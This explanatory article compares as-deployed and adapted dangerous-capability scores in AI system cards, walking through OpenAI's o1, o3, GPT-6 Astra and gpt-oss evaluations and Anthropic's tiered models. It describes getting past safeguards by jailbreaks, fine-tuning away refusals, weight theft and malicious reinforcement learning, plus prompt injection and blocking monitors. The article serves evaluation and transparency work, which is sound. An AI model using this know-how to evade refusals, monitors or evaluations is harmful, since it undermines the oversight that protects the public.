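# Reporting adapted and as-deployed capability scores side by side in AI system cards

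## What the two kinds of score measure

A system card is the document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to report its safety tests. Some developers call it a model card or model report. Much of it usually covers dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. To measure these, the developer gives the model questions or tasks, marks the results and publishes a score. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has capability sections on biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

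A developer gets an as-deployed score by running a capability test on the model exactly as users get it. To get an adapted score, the developer first trains the model to stop refusing requests or trains it on the skill that the test measures. The two scores can appear under the same model name and can differ by tens of points.

### What developers decide with the scores

Several developers have set capability thresholds in their policies, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them, without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish,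 given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach this threshold. OpenAI strengthened the protections against harmful cyber use in the public version. It also encrypted the model's checkpoints (versions saved during training), tightened access to them and monitored internal use.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses similar thresholds. "CB-1" is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. "CB-2" is the ability to stand in for the rare experts a team would need for a novel one. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 ability but judges that it lacks CB-2 ability. For CB-1 models, the company runs classifiers that screen conversations in real time, controls who is exempt from them, and protects the weights (the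 learned numbers that make up the model) against theft.

Anthropic bases such judgments on expert red-teaming and uplift trials as well as test scores. Uplift trials measure how much the model improves people's performance on a task. Once the safeguards for a threshold are in place, the company considers it less important to know exactly when a model crosses that threshold, and may discuss the crossing in less detail.

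### Three ways in which two scores can differ

Two scores reported under the same model name can differ because the testers used different weights, different safeguards, or different ways of running the model.

Further training changes a model's weights, and it may aim at compliance, skill, or both. A helpful-only model is trained to comply with requests that the released model would refuse. Anthropic lists it among the versions of a model that exist during training. But Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that there may be no unrestricted version to go back to. A developer that trains for helpfulness and refusal at the same time has to build a helpful-only model specially for the tests. The common labels are "pre-mitigation" for a model without its safety measures and "post-mitigation" for a model with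 them, but developers draw the line in different places. Bowen and colleagues found that models Meta had tested "without guardrails" in 2024 still refused some requests.

Some safeguards are in the model's weights, because the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests. Others are software outside the model, such as a classifier that blocks a question or an answer. A developer can switch off the outside software for a test, but the trained refusals remain until somebody changes the weights or finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around them.

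Scaffold and sampling can change a score as much as safety measures can, though they are unrelated to those measures. The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Sampling covers how many answers the testers draw and how they combine them into one result. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists three rules in a single entry: pass@12 for cyber challenges, where a task counts as solved if any of twelve attempts succeeds; often pass@1 for self-improvement tasks, which allows only one attempt; and consensus@32 for multiple-choice questions on biological risk, which takes the most common of 32 answers.

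Suppose a model solves 20% of tasks on average in a single attempt. If the attempts are independent and all tasks are equally hard, its pass@12 score is 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93%. If it always solves the same fifth of the tasks, its pass@12 score is still 20%. Most real cases presumably fall in between, so a reader needs the results for each task to convert one score into the other.

The configurations that matter for system cards compare as follows:

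| Configuration | Weights | Safeguards outside the weights | Scaffold and sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| As deployed | As released | On | What users get |
| Frozen | As released | On or off | Testers' choice |
| Helpful-only | Trained to comply | Normally off | Testers' choice |
| Skill-trained | Trained on the tested skill, often to comply as well | Normally off | Testers' choice |

### Why "frozen" does not mean "as deployed"

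A frozen score comes from released weights that the testers left unchanged. Every as-deployed score is therefore a frozen score, but a frozen score is not as-deployed if the testers switched off safeguards outside the model or used a scaffold that no customer has.

OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra on the main model without its production safeguards, and warns that they therefore measure only one layer of protection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 similarly reports tests of the model as a coding and computer-use agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in production. In the same group of tests, Anthropic used a helpful-only variant for a simulated influence campaign, so the group contains both frozen scores and an adapted one.

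Short descriptions can leave it unclear which configuration was tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports an Anthropic test on 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities. Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 "with safeguards disabled". That phrase could equally describe a frozen model with its classifiers off or a helpful-only variant.

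"As deployed" can refer to more than one configuration. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model with two levels of safeguards. Fable is for general use and has blocks on certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards in these fields, and only vetted customers get direct access to it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November versions. One set of weights can thus have two as-deployed scores, both correct, for different customers. OpenAI goes further with GPT-6 Astra, which it trained so that the model can refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, making its refusal rate depend partly on who is asking.

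### The arithmetic of refusals

If a refusal scores zero, then:

as-deployed score = (1 − refusal rate) × accuracy on answered items

Suppose a developer tests a model on 200 questions. As deployed, the model answers 80 questions (40%) and refuses the other 120. It gets 40 of the 80 right (50%), so its score is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. The developer then tests a helpful-only variant, which answers every question and gets 96 right, or 48%. After further training on the tested skill, the variant gets 112 right, or 56%.

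The first score is 20% and the last is 56%, a gap of 36 points. Removing the refusals accounts for 28 of those points. Training on the skill accounts for the other 8, raising the score by a sixth, from 48% to 56%. Most of the gap was therefore ability that the released model already had but did not show because it refused the tasks. Someone who saw only the first and last scores might wrongly conclude that training had nearly tripled the model's ability.

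The 28 points are a net figure. If the helpful-only variant still gets the original 40 questions right, its other 56 correct answers come from the 120 questions that the released model refused, a success rate of 47%, slightly below the 50% on the rest. Those questions may be harder, or the training against refusals may have reduced the model's skill. In a footnote to their proposed reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) mention two chemical and biological tests on which OpenAI's 2024 model o1 scored better with its mitigations than without them. They take this as a sign that helpful-only training may lower performance. But when Bowen and colleagues tested helpful-only versions of Meta's Llama 3 models, these kept their accuracy on WMDP-Chem, a multiple-choice chemistry test, while refusing far less.

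The split also depends on the order of the steps. If the developer had trained the skill before removing the refusals, the model would have answered 40% of the questions with 56% accuracy, for a score of 22.4%. The training would appear to have added only 2.4 points, and removing the refusals would then add 33.6. Because the two effects multiply, the same training raises the score much less in a model that refuses most questions than in one that refuses none.

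A reader also can't tell from the as-deployed score alone how many questions a model refused and how many it got wrong. A score of 20% may come from the invented model above, from a model that refuses nothing and gets a fifth of the questions right, or from one that refuses 75% and gets 80% of the rest right. An attacker with a working jailbreak would probably get far more out of the last of these. The score also depends on how testers count refusals. If they dropped refused questions instead of marking them wrong, they would report 50% for the invented model from the same run.

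Bowen and colleagues measured refusal and accuracy separately in four 2024 models, all since replaced by newer ones. They estimated knowledge with the roughly 400 multiple-choice questions in WMDP-Chem, which the models almost never refused. To measure compliance, they had a model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter rated unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both had 70–75% accuracy, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests and o1 with only 10–15%. The sample of 39 requests is small, but the difference is large. A single score that counted refusals as zero would have made o1 look much less knowledgeable than GPT-4o.

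Some products send blocked questions to another model, so a blocked question can still be answered correctly. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer the queries that Fable's safeguards catch. In Fable 5.2, according to Help Net Security, blocked cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Opus 5. The formula then needs a second term, the share of rerouted questions multiplied by the other model's accuracy on them. If a weaker model took over the 120 refused questions in the example and got 30% of them right, the product would score 38%, and nearly half of its correct answers would come from the weaker model. Anthropic put the average rerouting rate for Fable 5 at under 5% of sessions, but that figure covers ordinary use. The share would presumably be much higher on a test made up of dangerous questions.

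### Whose access each score describes

The as-deployed score estimates what an ordinary user can get, which is 20% in the example. A determined attacker may get more. Bowen and colleagues treat results from models with safeguards as a lower bound on possible harm, because people keep finding new jailbreaks.

The helpful-only score, 48%, estimates how well the model performs for someone who has bypassed its safeguards. That person might use a jailbreak, steal the weights, or remove the refusals by misusing a fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a hosted model on their own data. A jailbreak that works on only some questions may recover less than the full 48%.

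The skill-trained score, 56%, is an estimate of the performance that someone able to retrain the model can get from it. It depends on the adaptation budget (the compute, staff time, data and number of attempts used in training), so an attacker with a larger budget might exceed 56%. Not every developer has covered retraining. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute noted that one developer had tested a helpful-only model but had not mentioned fine-tuning for a domain or task.

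Bowen and colleagues argue that a good result on one kind of test doesn't make the other unnecessary. If a helpful-only model can do nothing dangerous, refusals seem to matter little for the current model, but testing them shows whether the safeguards will be ready for a more capable successor. Dangerous abilities still matter when refusals are reliable, because an attacker may find a way around them. I think those abilities also come within reach if the model's weights leak. Testing a helpful-only variant adds a risk because the variant itself could be stolen, so the paper recommends strict access controls for it.

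They base their release advice on both results. A model with dangerous capabilities and strong refusals may be fit for release through a restricted online service, provided the developer keeps the weights secure and unpublished. Weak refusals need not prevent the release of a model without dangerous capabilities, but the developer should fix them before the next model. If a model has both dangerous capabilities and weak refusals, they advise against any deployment until the safeguards improve.

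Suppose a policy sets the danger line at 50% on the invented test. A developer that keeps the weights on its own well-guarded servers and offers no fine-tuning could cite the 20% and 48% scores and release the model. If it published the weights, anyone with the data and computing power to repeat the retraining could reach 56%, which is over the line.

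## OpenAI's system cards, from o1 to GPT-6 Astra

In December 2024 OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in a long written chain of thought before answering. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) gave results for two variants of the model, "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation". OpenAI has since replaced o1 with far more capable models, so the scores are out of date, but the pairs still show how such figures work in print and how easily a reader can confuse the two.

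The pre-mitigation o1 was a research model that OpenAI did not release in any product. It had gone through "different post-training procedures" from the released model and lacked the extra safety training that the post-mitigation o1 had. Both definitions concern the model's weights. OpenAI also runs classifiers around its products to block unsafe use, and neither definition specifies whether these were on during the tests.

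### The chemical and biological results

OpenAI ran ten kinds of chemical and biological test. The table gives the results stated in the card's text; other values are in charts. Some results are relative to GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous flagship model.

| Test | Pre-mitigation o1 | Post-mitigation o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on five stages of making a biological threat | Good on four stages, poor on the first (ideation) | Not stated |
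| Win rate against human experts' answers: accuracy / understanding / ease of execution | 75% / 69% / 80% | No overall rate, because of refusals |
| Six biologists answering questions with the model's help for a week | Variant not named | Variant not named |
| Laboratory tools: AlphaFold task / finding a virus sequence / ordering DNA | 0% / 83% / 0% | 0% / 83% / 0% |
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 multiple-choice questions | Not stated | 59% |
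| ProtocolQA, 108 open-ended questions | 6 points above GPT-4o | 8 points above GPT-4o |
| BioLP-Bench, short answers on laboratory protocols | 33–34% | 33–34% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | Between 57% and 80% | Between 57% and 80% |
| Tacit knowledge, 50 open-ended questions | At least 11 points above GPT-4o | At least 11 points above GPT-4o |
| Designing novel weapons, 34 scenarios | 22 Medium, 12 Low | None reported |

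All six biologists found "o1" significantly useful beyond what the internet gave them. OpenAI wrote that "o1" meant the post-mitigation model unless it noted otherwise, which implies that they used the variant with safety training. This is hard to reconcile with that variant's refusals of similar questions. OpenAI repeated the exercise with seven experts for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model from January 2025, and said that they used the pre-mitigation variant. The six biologists probably used a pre-mitigation variant too, but OpenAI did not say so.

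Where the table has two comparable scores, they are nearly the same, but this doesn't show that the safety training was weak. In ProtocolQA, the model reads a published laboratory protocol with a serious error and has to explain how to fix the procedure. A biology student might ask the same thing, so the model has little reason to refuse. But in the o3-mini card, OpenAI reported that post-mitigation models reliably refused the long questions about biological threats, while the pre-mitigation o3-mini did well enough for OpenAI to call the test close to saturated.

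Two equal scores can also mean that neither variant could operate the software. Both variants of o3-mini scored 0% on ordering DNA with OpenAI's own scaffold. With a web-browsing scaffold from Ranger, a software-testing company, the pre-mitigation variant succeeded 92% of the time and the post-mitigation variant never did. The post-mitigation variant probably refused, which only became visible once the scaffold was good enough for the task. For o1, OpenAI reported Ranger results only for the post-mitigation variant, so readers can't make the same comparison.

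OpenAI described the tool results as success rates over 10 attempts. A rate of 83% isn't possible with 10 attempts, but 10 successes in 12 would give 83%, and 11 in 12 would give o3-mini's 92%, so the number of attempts in the card is probably wrong. This makes little difference to these results, but readers need the number of attempts to judge a gap between two variants.

### Why the safer variant sometimes scored higher

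On ProtocolQA's 108 questions, post-mitigation o1 beat pre-mitigation o1 by 2 points, or about two answers. The gap for o3-mini was larger, 23% against 18%, or about five answers. If each variant had answered every question once, independently, chance would typically produce a difference of about 5.5 points between two equally good models, so neither gap is good evidence that one variant knew more.

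In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1. In the task of finding a virus sequence online, the post-mitigation variant succeeded every time and the pre-mitigation variant never did. Chance can't easily explain this difference, and safety training seems unlikely to have taught the model to find a file. The cause is probably the "different post-training procedures". The released model may have had more practice at following instructions and using tools, along with its training to refuse.

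McCaslin and colleagues suspected that training a model to comply may reduce its skill. Under OpenAI's definition, the pre-mitigation model may also score lower because it missed some useful training that the released model received. In both cases, the pre-mitigation score understates what the released model could do if somebody got past its refusals, so the higher of the two scores is the better estimate of ability.

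The pre-mitigation o1 was also more restrained than its label suggests. On OpenAI's standard set of requests for disallowed content, it avoided an unsafe answer 96% to 100% of the time, depending on the category, compared with 98% to 100% for the post-mitigation model. The pre-mitigation o1-preview did so only 87% of the time for non-violent illicit requests and 57% of the time in one category of sexual content. Two models with the same "pre-mitigation" label could therefore behave quite differently. These figures don't show how often the pre-mitigation o1 declined to help, because an answer can be safe without being a refusal.

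OpenAI sometimes reported a single score for the two variants. In one chart on agentic tasks, where the model works through several steps with tools, the bar labeled "o1" shows the higher of their pass rates, as a footnote explains. This is a reasonable way to estimate the most the model can do, but readers who miss the footnote will assume the bar shows the released model's performance.

### Where only one variant has a result

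The win rates in the table come from a larger evaluation, in which OpenAI had 46 biology experts make thousands of comparisons between answers from several models and answers by human experts. The human experts could use the internet, and OpenAI picked each of their answers at random from the three best. The evaluators also judged answers from post-mitigation models, but OpenAI published no overall win rates for those models "since they consistently refuse on certain stages".

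An average over the stages would indeed have been hard to interpret. Suppose a model refuses everything on two of the five stages and wins 75% of the comparisons on the other three. Its overall win rate is 45% if refusals count as losses. If they are excluded, it is 75%, but that covers only the stages the model answered. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by reporting a refusal rate and a win rate for each stage. Instead, the 75% reported for accuracy comes from a model that no customer had, and there is no equivalent figure for the model customers used.

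OpenAI also left post-mitigation o1 out of a test of political persuasion because it refused the task. People in the test chose the more convincing of two short messages, and pre-mitigation o1 won 47.1% of the time against GPT-4o.

For novel weapons, OpenAI tested only the pre-mitigation model. Experts from Signature Science, a national security and life sciences company, wrote scenarios to test whether the model could help create new chemical or biological threats. They rated 22 of the 34 scenarios Medium, 12 Low, and none High or Critical. They found that the model was good at pulling together published literature but gave no significant help, beyond existing resources, in designing novel and feasible threats. The proportion of Medium ratings depends on which scenarios the experts chose to write, so it can't be compared with another model's. The absence of any High rating matters more,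 and it is stronger evidence because the pre-mitigation model refuses less often.

A parallel exercise on radiological and nuclear weapons did produce a result for each variant. Nine experts held 42 conversations with a pre-mitigation model, and after review 32 of the conversations had a Low rating and 10 had a Medium rating. The post-mitigation model refused all the Medium and High prompts, and in this one case the refusals lowered OpenAI's rating for this kind of weapon to Low.

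### The rule that used the post-mitigation rating

OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities is its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. In 2024 its risk levels were Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation rating was Medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that rating was High or below. An internal Safety Advisory Group set the ratings after reviewing the test results.

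Under this rule, a model rated "Medium" on a scorecard could have had more than medium ability, though even a reader who knew the rule could easily conclude otherwise. A model with High ability in biology could have gone on sale if the group accepted that its safeguards brought the risk down to Medium. The published rating would then have depended on those safeguards holding, and readers could have learned little from it about what someone who stole the weights could do.

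This difference did not matter for o1. The group rated the pre-mitigation model Medium overall, with Medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, and Low for cybersecurity and autonomy. It gave the post-mitigation model the same ratings "to err on the side of caution". A reader might therefore make the opposite mistake and assume that safeguards had lowered o1's rating to Medium, when the model was rated Medium without them.

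On the web page for the o3-mini card, OpenAI wrote that the Safety Advisory Group had recommended a Medium rating for the pre-mitigation model. The rule, which is about the post-mitigation rating, appears two sentences later. A hurried reader would probably apply the rule to the pre-mitigation rating without noticing that the two concern different variants.

All the cybersecurity scores that OpenAI stated for o1 came from the post-mitigation model, which solved 46% of hacking challenges at high-school level, 13% at college level and 13% at professional level, with 12 attempts at each. OpenAI used these scores to support a Low rating for both variants. The scores would understate the model's ability if it refused any of the challenges, and OpenAI did not report how often it refused.

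### The complaint about checkpoints

OpenAI's figures showed o1 doing worse on the hacking challenges than o1-preview, which had solved 50%, 25% and 16%. When the analyst Dylan Patel pointed out that o1 looked worse than its predecessor on several of OpenAI's tests, an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that some of the results, those from the Preparedness tests, came from an earlier checkpoint that was not as good at following instructions as the release version. He said the tests were meant to certify that a model is not dangerous rather than to show off its abilities.

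In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had defeated the purpose of a system card by testing a weaker model, calling it o1 and publishing the results alongside the stronger one. On 11 December he asked the company which parts of the card described the released model, and two days later he had no substantive answer. He also objected to OpenAI using the scores to decide that the model was safe, because it described them as a lower bound on what the model could do, and that decision requires an upper bound.

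In the original card's introduction to the Preparedness tests, OpenAI warned that the "model tested below as the o1 model was a near-final, post-mitigation model", but did not explain there how the released model differed. On 19 December, two weeks after publication, OpenAI (2024) added a passage that named two checkpoints, "o1-near-final-checkpoint" and "o1-dec5-release". It had used the release version for the tests of refusals, jailbreaks and similar behaviour, but "external red teaming and preparedness evaluations were conducted on o1-near-final-checkpoint". OpenAI described the later changes as small improvements in following formats and instructions, with the same base model, and had "determined that prior frontier testing results are applicable".

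This answers part of the complaint. Mowshowitz had wrongly assumed that the refusal tests were also run on an old checkpoint. He also assumed that METR, a research nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, had worked with the final model, but according to the card, METR had an earlier checkpoint.

On the dangerous-capability tests, though, he was right, and OpenAI's reassurance is weaker than it looks. The company had attributed o1's poor results on the hacking challenges largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions. It then said that the released o1 followed instructions better than the checkpoint it had tested. Together, these statements suggest that the released model would have scored higher than the printed 13%, though they don't show that it would have reached Medium for cybersecurity.

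METR's results suggest how much such practical skills can matter. With a simple scaffold, o1 seemed to do worse than a publicly available model. With a slightly adapted scaffold, which chose among six options at each step, it did better than the best public model did on the simple one. Even then, METR estimated that around 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, for example because the model misused the tools.

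So the "post-mitigation" scores for these tests in the o1 card came from a safety-trained model close to the released one, and are not strictly as-deployed scores. By the time OpenAI explained this, it had launched an improved o1 on 17 December, which the card does not cover. OpenAI did better with o3-mini, whose post-mitigation scores came from the final checkpoint as of 31 January 2025 unless OpenAI specified otherwise.

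OpenAI still used the labels "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation" loosely. In early 2025 it published a card for deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. The card has pre- and post-mitigation columns for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page for the model to follow. The mitigations it lists include new safety training and limits outside the model, such as a block on opening web addresses that the agent made up. The columns show how often attacks succeeded, so a lower post-mitigation figure indicates better safety, whereas in a test of biological knowledge a lower figure may only mean that the model refused to answer.

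### The second framework and the o3 card

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework with a second version, and the card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini was the first to use it. The Safety Advisory Group now asked whether a model reached the High threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. Persuasion was no longer one of the areas. OpenAI reported that neither model reached High in any of them. If either had, OpenAI would have had to produce a separate Safeguards Report.

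This arrangement is clearer than the old one because it separates what a model can do from how well its safeguards work. In the o3 card, OpenAI tested one safeguard directly. It took 309 unsafe conversations that red-teamers had found in about a thousand hours of work on biological risks, and simulated a monitor that blocks dangerous answers. The monitor missed four, a detection rate of 98.7%. OpenAI warned that the test did not cover attackers who change their approach after being blocked. The figure is still more informative than a post-mitigation rating, which combined capability and protection in a single word.

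OpenAI also changed the names of the variants. The card has "helpful-only" models and "launch candidates", the latter being the versions that OpenAI intended to release. The second set of results survived, but not as a regular column. OpenAI reported whichever variants it considered relevant to a test, and o3 could also have web browsing on or off:

| Test | Variant of o3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
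| Long questions on biological threats | Helpful-only | Above 20% in each category |
| Long questions on biological threats | Launch candidate | Refused all operational planning steps |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Helpful-only, browsing | The only result above the median expert's 42% |
| Professional hacking challenges | No browsing; refusals not specified | 59% with 12 attempts |
| SWE-bench Verified, 477 coding tasks | Helpful-only | 71% |
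| SWE-Lancer, freelance programming | Helpful-only, browsing | $76,250 earned |
| SWE-Lancer, freelance programming | Launch candidate, no browsing | $86,100 earned |
| Reproducing OpenAI engineers' code changes | Launch candidate, no browsing | 44% |
| PaperBench, replicating research papers | Launch candidate, no browsing | 18% |

Combining these results into a profile of "o3" would be wrong because they come from different variants. The 71% on SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI called state of the art, comes from a model that customers could not use. Unlike the plain launch candidate, the best variant on ProtocolQA both had no refusals and could search the web, where discussions of the published questions may have helped it. On SWE-Lancer, the helpful-only model with browsing had the highest accuracy on individual coding tasks, at 55%, but earned less than the launch candidate. Ordinary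 programming jobs are unlikely to trigger refusals, so the difference in earnings probably comes from browsing, other training or chance.

One of the cybersecurity tests was better designed. OpenAI built a simulated company network and tested o3 and o4-mini on it with and without refusals, and with and without browsing. No variant could break through the network alone or with hints, but both models could when OpenAI gave them part of the solution as code. Because the variants without refusals failed too, refusals can't explain the failures, and the result supports a rating below High much better than o1's hacking scores did.

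The o3 card describes the training behind these variants only briefly. OpenAI wrote that it had used "custom post-training (e.g., to create a 'helpful-only' model)", along with scaffolds and prompting. It stated how many attempts the models had at several of the tests, but not the data or computing power that went into this training. It described no training on the skills under test, though the "e.g." means there could have been some. Later in 2025, OpenAI did train a version of its open-weight model, gpt-oss, specifically for dangerous skills. For o3, the safest reading is that the helpful-only scores show what the model could do without refusals, but not how much further training could add. OpenAI called the results lower bounds and named additional fine-tuning as one way to exceed them.

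Comparisons with older models also need care, because the o1 in a 2025 chart is not always the version OpenAI tested in December 2024. OpenAI reran some tests on the latest live version of o1 and warned that the values might differ from those in the o1 card. For other tests, it copied the old values.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical ability, the top level of the framework, in the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra. It based this on expert assessments and several days of internal tests. It later confirmed the rating and released the model, which it described in the system card as the most capable it had broadly deployed (OpenAI, 2026).

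Under the 2024 rule, a post-mitigation rating of Critical would have stopped even further development. That rating took safeguards into account, whereas Critical now describes what the model can do and stays the same when OpenAI adds safeguards. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra has such ability "given the appropriate tools and access", which most users presumably lack. The rating alone doesn't show which variant produced the test scores or how much training OpenAI gave that variant before the tests.

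OpenAI also makes the two versions harder to tell apart by using one name, "GPT-6 Astra", for both the model that earned the Critical rating and the product that the public gets. Anthropic sells its more and less restricted versions under two names, Mythos and Fable. The public version of Astra has extra cyber protections and stricter refusals for users flagged as high risk. The encrypted checkpoints, and the stricter isolation that Campus Technology also lists, control where the model can run and who can copy it. They don't alter the answers that a customer receives, so they can't account for a difference between an as-deployed score and an adapted one.

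In its safety overview, OpenAI reports that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, to difficult requests drawn from real use and red-teaming. It calls the change a Pareto improvement because Astra also refuses fewer harmless requests. The change makes the two models' as-deployed scores on dangerous tasks harder to compare, because Astra could be more capable than Sol and still score lower if it refuses more of those tasks.

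OpenAI now keeps a dated list of changes in the Astra card. A similar list in the o1 card would have spared readers some confusion. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests and had put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", agents that run continuously and use Astra as their model. A dot may have tools and working time that an ordinary chat lacks, so a score for Astra in a chat window would not be an as-deployed score for a dot.

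## gpt-oss: scores before and after malicious fine-tuning

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two models whose weights anyone can download. Users can run them on their own machines, without OpenAI's classifiers, and train them further. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that attackers could remove the refusals or train the models for harm, and that OpenAI could not add safeguards or revoke access afterwards.

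An as-deployed score covers only the users who leave an open-weight model unchanged. To estimate what other people could do with gpt-oss, OpenAI attacked the larger model before release. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They tested the model with its refusals intact, with its refusals trained away, and after reinforcement learning on biology or cybersecurity. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and is trained to give more of the kinds of answer that earn a reward. OpenAI had not described any such training for o3 on the tested skills.

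### The attacker and the training

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and a large computing budget (for example, seven figures in US dollars). This attacker could do a lot of extra training but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

"Seven figures" covers a wide range of budgets. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, $1 million would buy 500,000 hours, about a quarter of the original run, and $5 million would buy more than the whole run. An attacker who can't train such a model from scratch presumably has a budget near the lower end. The researchers did not publish how much compute they used for their own training, so it is unclear whether the adapted scores reflect the full hypothetical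 budget or a small part of it.

They made one variant only to comply, by rewarding the model for answering unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its performance on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. For the biology variant, they combined this compliance training with practice at using a web browser and with several kinds of biology data:

- public sets of biology and chemistry questions;
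- OpenAI's internal sets, including one made with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific;
- laboratory protocols into which o3 had inserted errors for the model to find.

They added the faulty protocols because early experiments had shown that the model was furthest from human experts at finding such errors.

The researchers trained the cybersecurity variant on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text. It could use a terminal with standard security tools and browse the web, except for sites with solutions to the challenges. The researchers kept the hardest, "professional" challenges for the final test. They described the training only in general terms, to avoid guiding real attackers, and did not release the retrained weights.

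OpenAI did no malicious fine-tuning for AI self-improvement, the third area in its framework. It thought the model was far from the High threshold there and that a little more training was unlikely to change this.

### What changed in biology

The team used four main biology tests, three of which OpenAI had already used for o1. Gryphon Free Response consists of long questions about making a biological threat. The tacit-knowledge test has multiple-choice questions whose answers come mostly from laboratory experience or personal contacts. ProtocolQA uses published protocols with errors added. The new test, TroubleshootingBench, uses faulty protocols that experts wrote from their own work, so the model can't look them up.

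*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al.) shows most of the scores only as bars in a chart. The model scores below come from the website PaperNotes, which transcribed the chart in its summary of the paper. They are unofficial, and one value for o3 conflicts with the paper's text, so differences of a point or two mean little. The human baselines come from OpenAI.

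| Condition of gpt-oss-120b | Gryphon Free Response | Tacit knowledge | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals intact | 0.0% | 68.0% | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| Refusals trained away | 62.5% | 67.0% | 22.5% | 23.7% |
| Same, with browsing | 66.9% | 75.4% | 25.6% | 24.6% |
| Same, with browsing and biology training | 71.5% | 75.7% | 28.2% | 25.7% |
| Human expert baseline | About 20% | 80% | 54% | 36.4% |

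The model scored 0.0% on the Gryphon test entirely because it refused to answer. Once it complied, it scored 62.5%, about three times the expert baseline. Browsing and biology training together added only another 9 points.

The other three tests are harmless enough that the model rarely refuses, so removing the refusals made little difference to the scores. On ProtocolQA, which has 108 questions, the complying variant scored 4 points lower, or about four questions. The final gain over the original was 1.7 points, or about two questions. Neither difference is good evidence of a real change. Even with training aimed at this skill, the model scored only about half as well as the experts.

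The human baselines also need careful reading. On tacit knowledge, 80% is the score for the experts' most common answers. OpenAI also reports 63% for an individual expert at the 80th percentile. The model scored above 63% before any malicious training, but remained below 80% after it. For ProtocolQA, OpenAI calls 54% a consensus baseline in the model card, while Wallace and colleagues call it the 80th percentile. The tuned model reached neither that score nor the median expert's 42%.

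Browsing accounts for nearly all of the gain on tacit knowledge, but some of that gain may be possible without retraining. OpenAI had already trained the released model to use a browser, and the first row of the table appears to show its scores without one. The study could separate the effects of browsing and retraining more clearly by running the unmodified model with a browser on every test.

Wallace and colleagues also ran four tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and found that the tuned models did about as well as o3 on average. According to the transcribed scores, the variant with biology training did worse on three of these tests than the variant that only complied and browsed, although it had done better on all four tests in the table above. The differences are small and could be noise, but they could also mean that the extra data suited OpenAI's own tests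 better than biology in general, since Gryphon Scientific had helped make some of the training data and two of those tests.

The largest drop was in virology troubleshooting, where the variant without browsing or biology training scored 42.2% and the most heavily trained one scored 36.4%. A developer that published only the "maximum" variant's score would understate what the model could do in virology.

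The researchers also tried to raise the biology scores by taking the most common of many answers, but this did not improve the tacit-knowledge result. They then considered whether an attacker could quickly raise the scores by training gpt-oss on the biology texts that OpenAI had removed or reduced in its original training data. They thought quick gains might be unlikely, because OpenAI's o4-mini had about twice as much biology-related data and did no better after the same compliance training. This evidence is indirect because it comes from a different model, and the researchers list further training on the missing documents as something that could still raise the scores.

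### Why cybersecurity barely moved

On the professional hacking challenges, the trained variant, which OpenAI calls "cybermax", scored slightly higher than the original model, but the difference was within the error bars. OpenAI reported that cybermax scored 3 percentage points below o3. It left cybermax out of the results for college-level challenges because it had trained cybermax on them.

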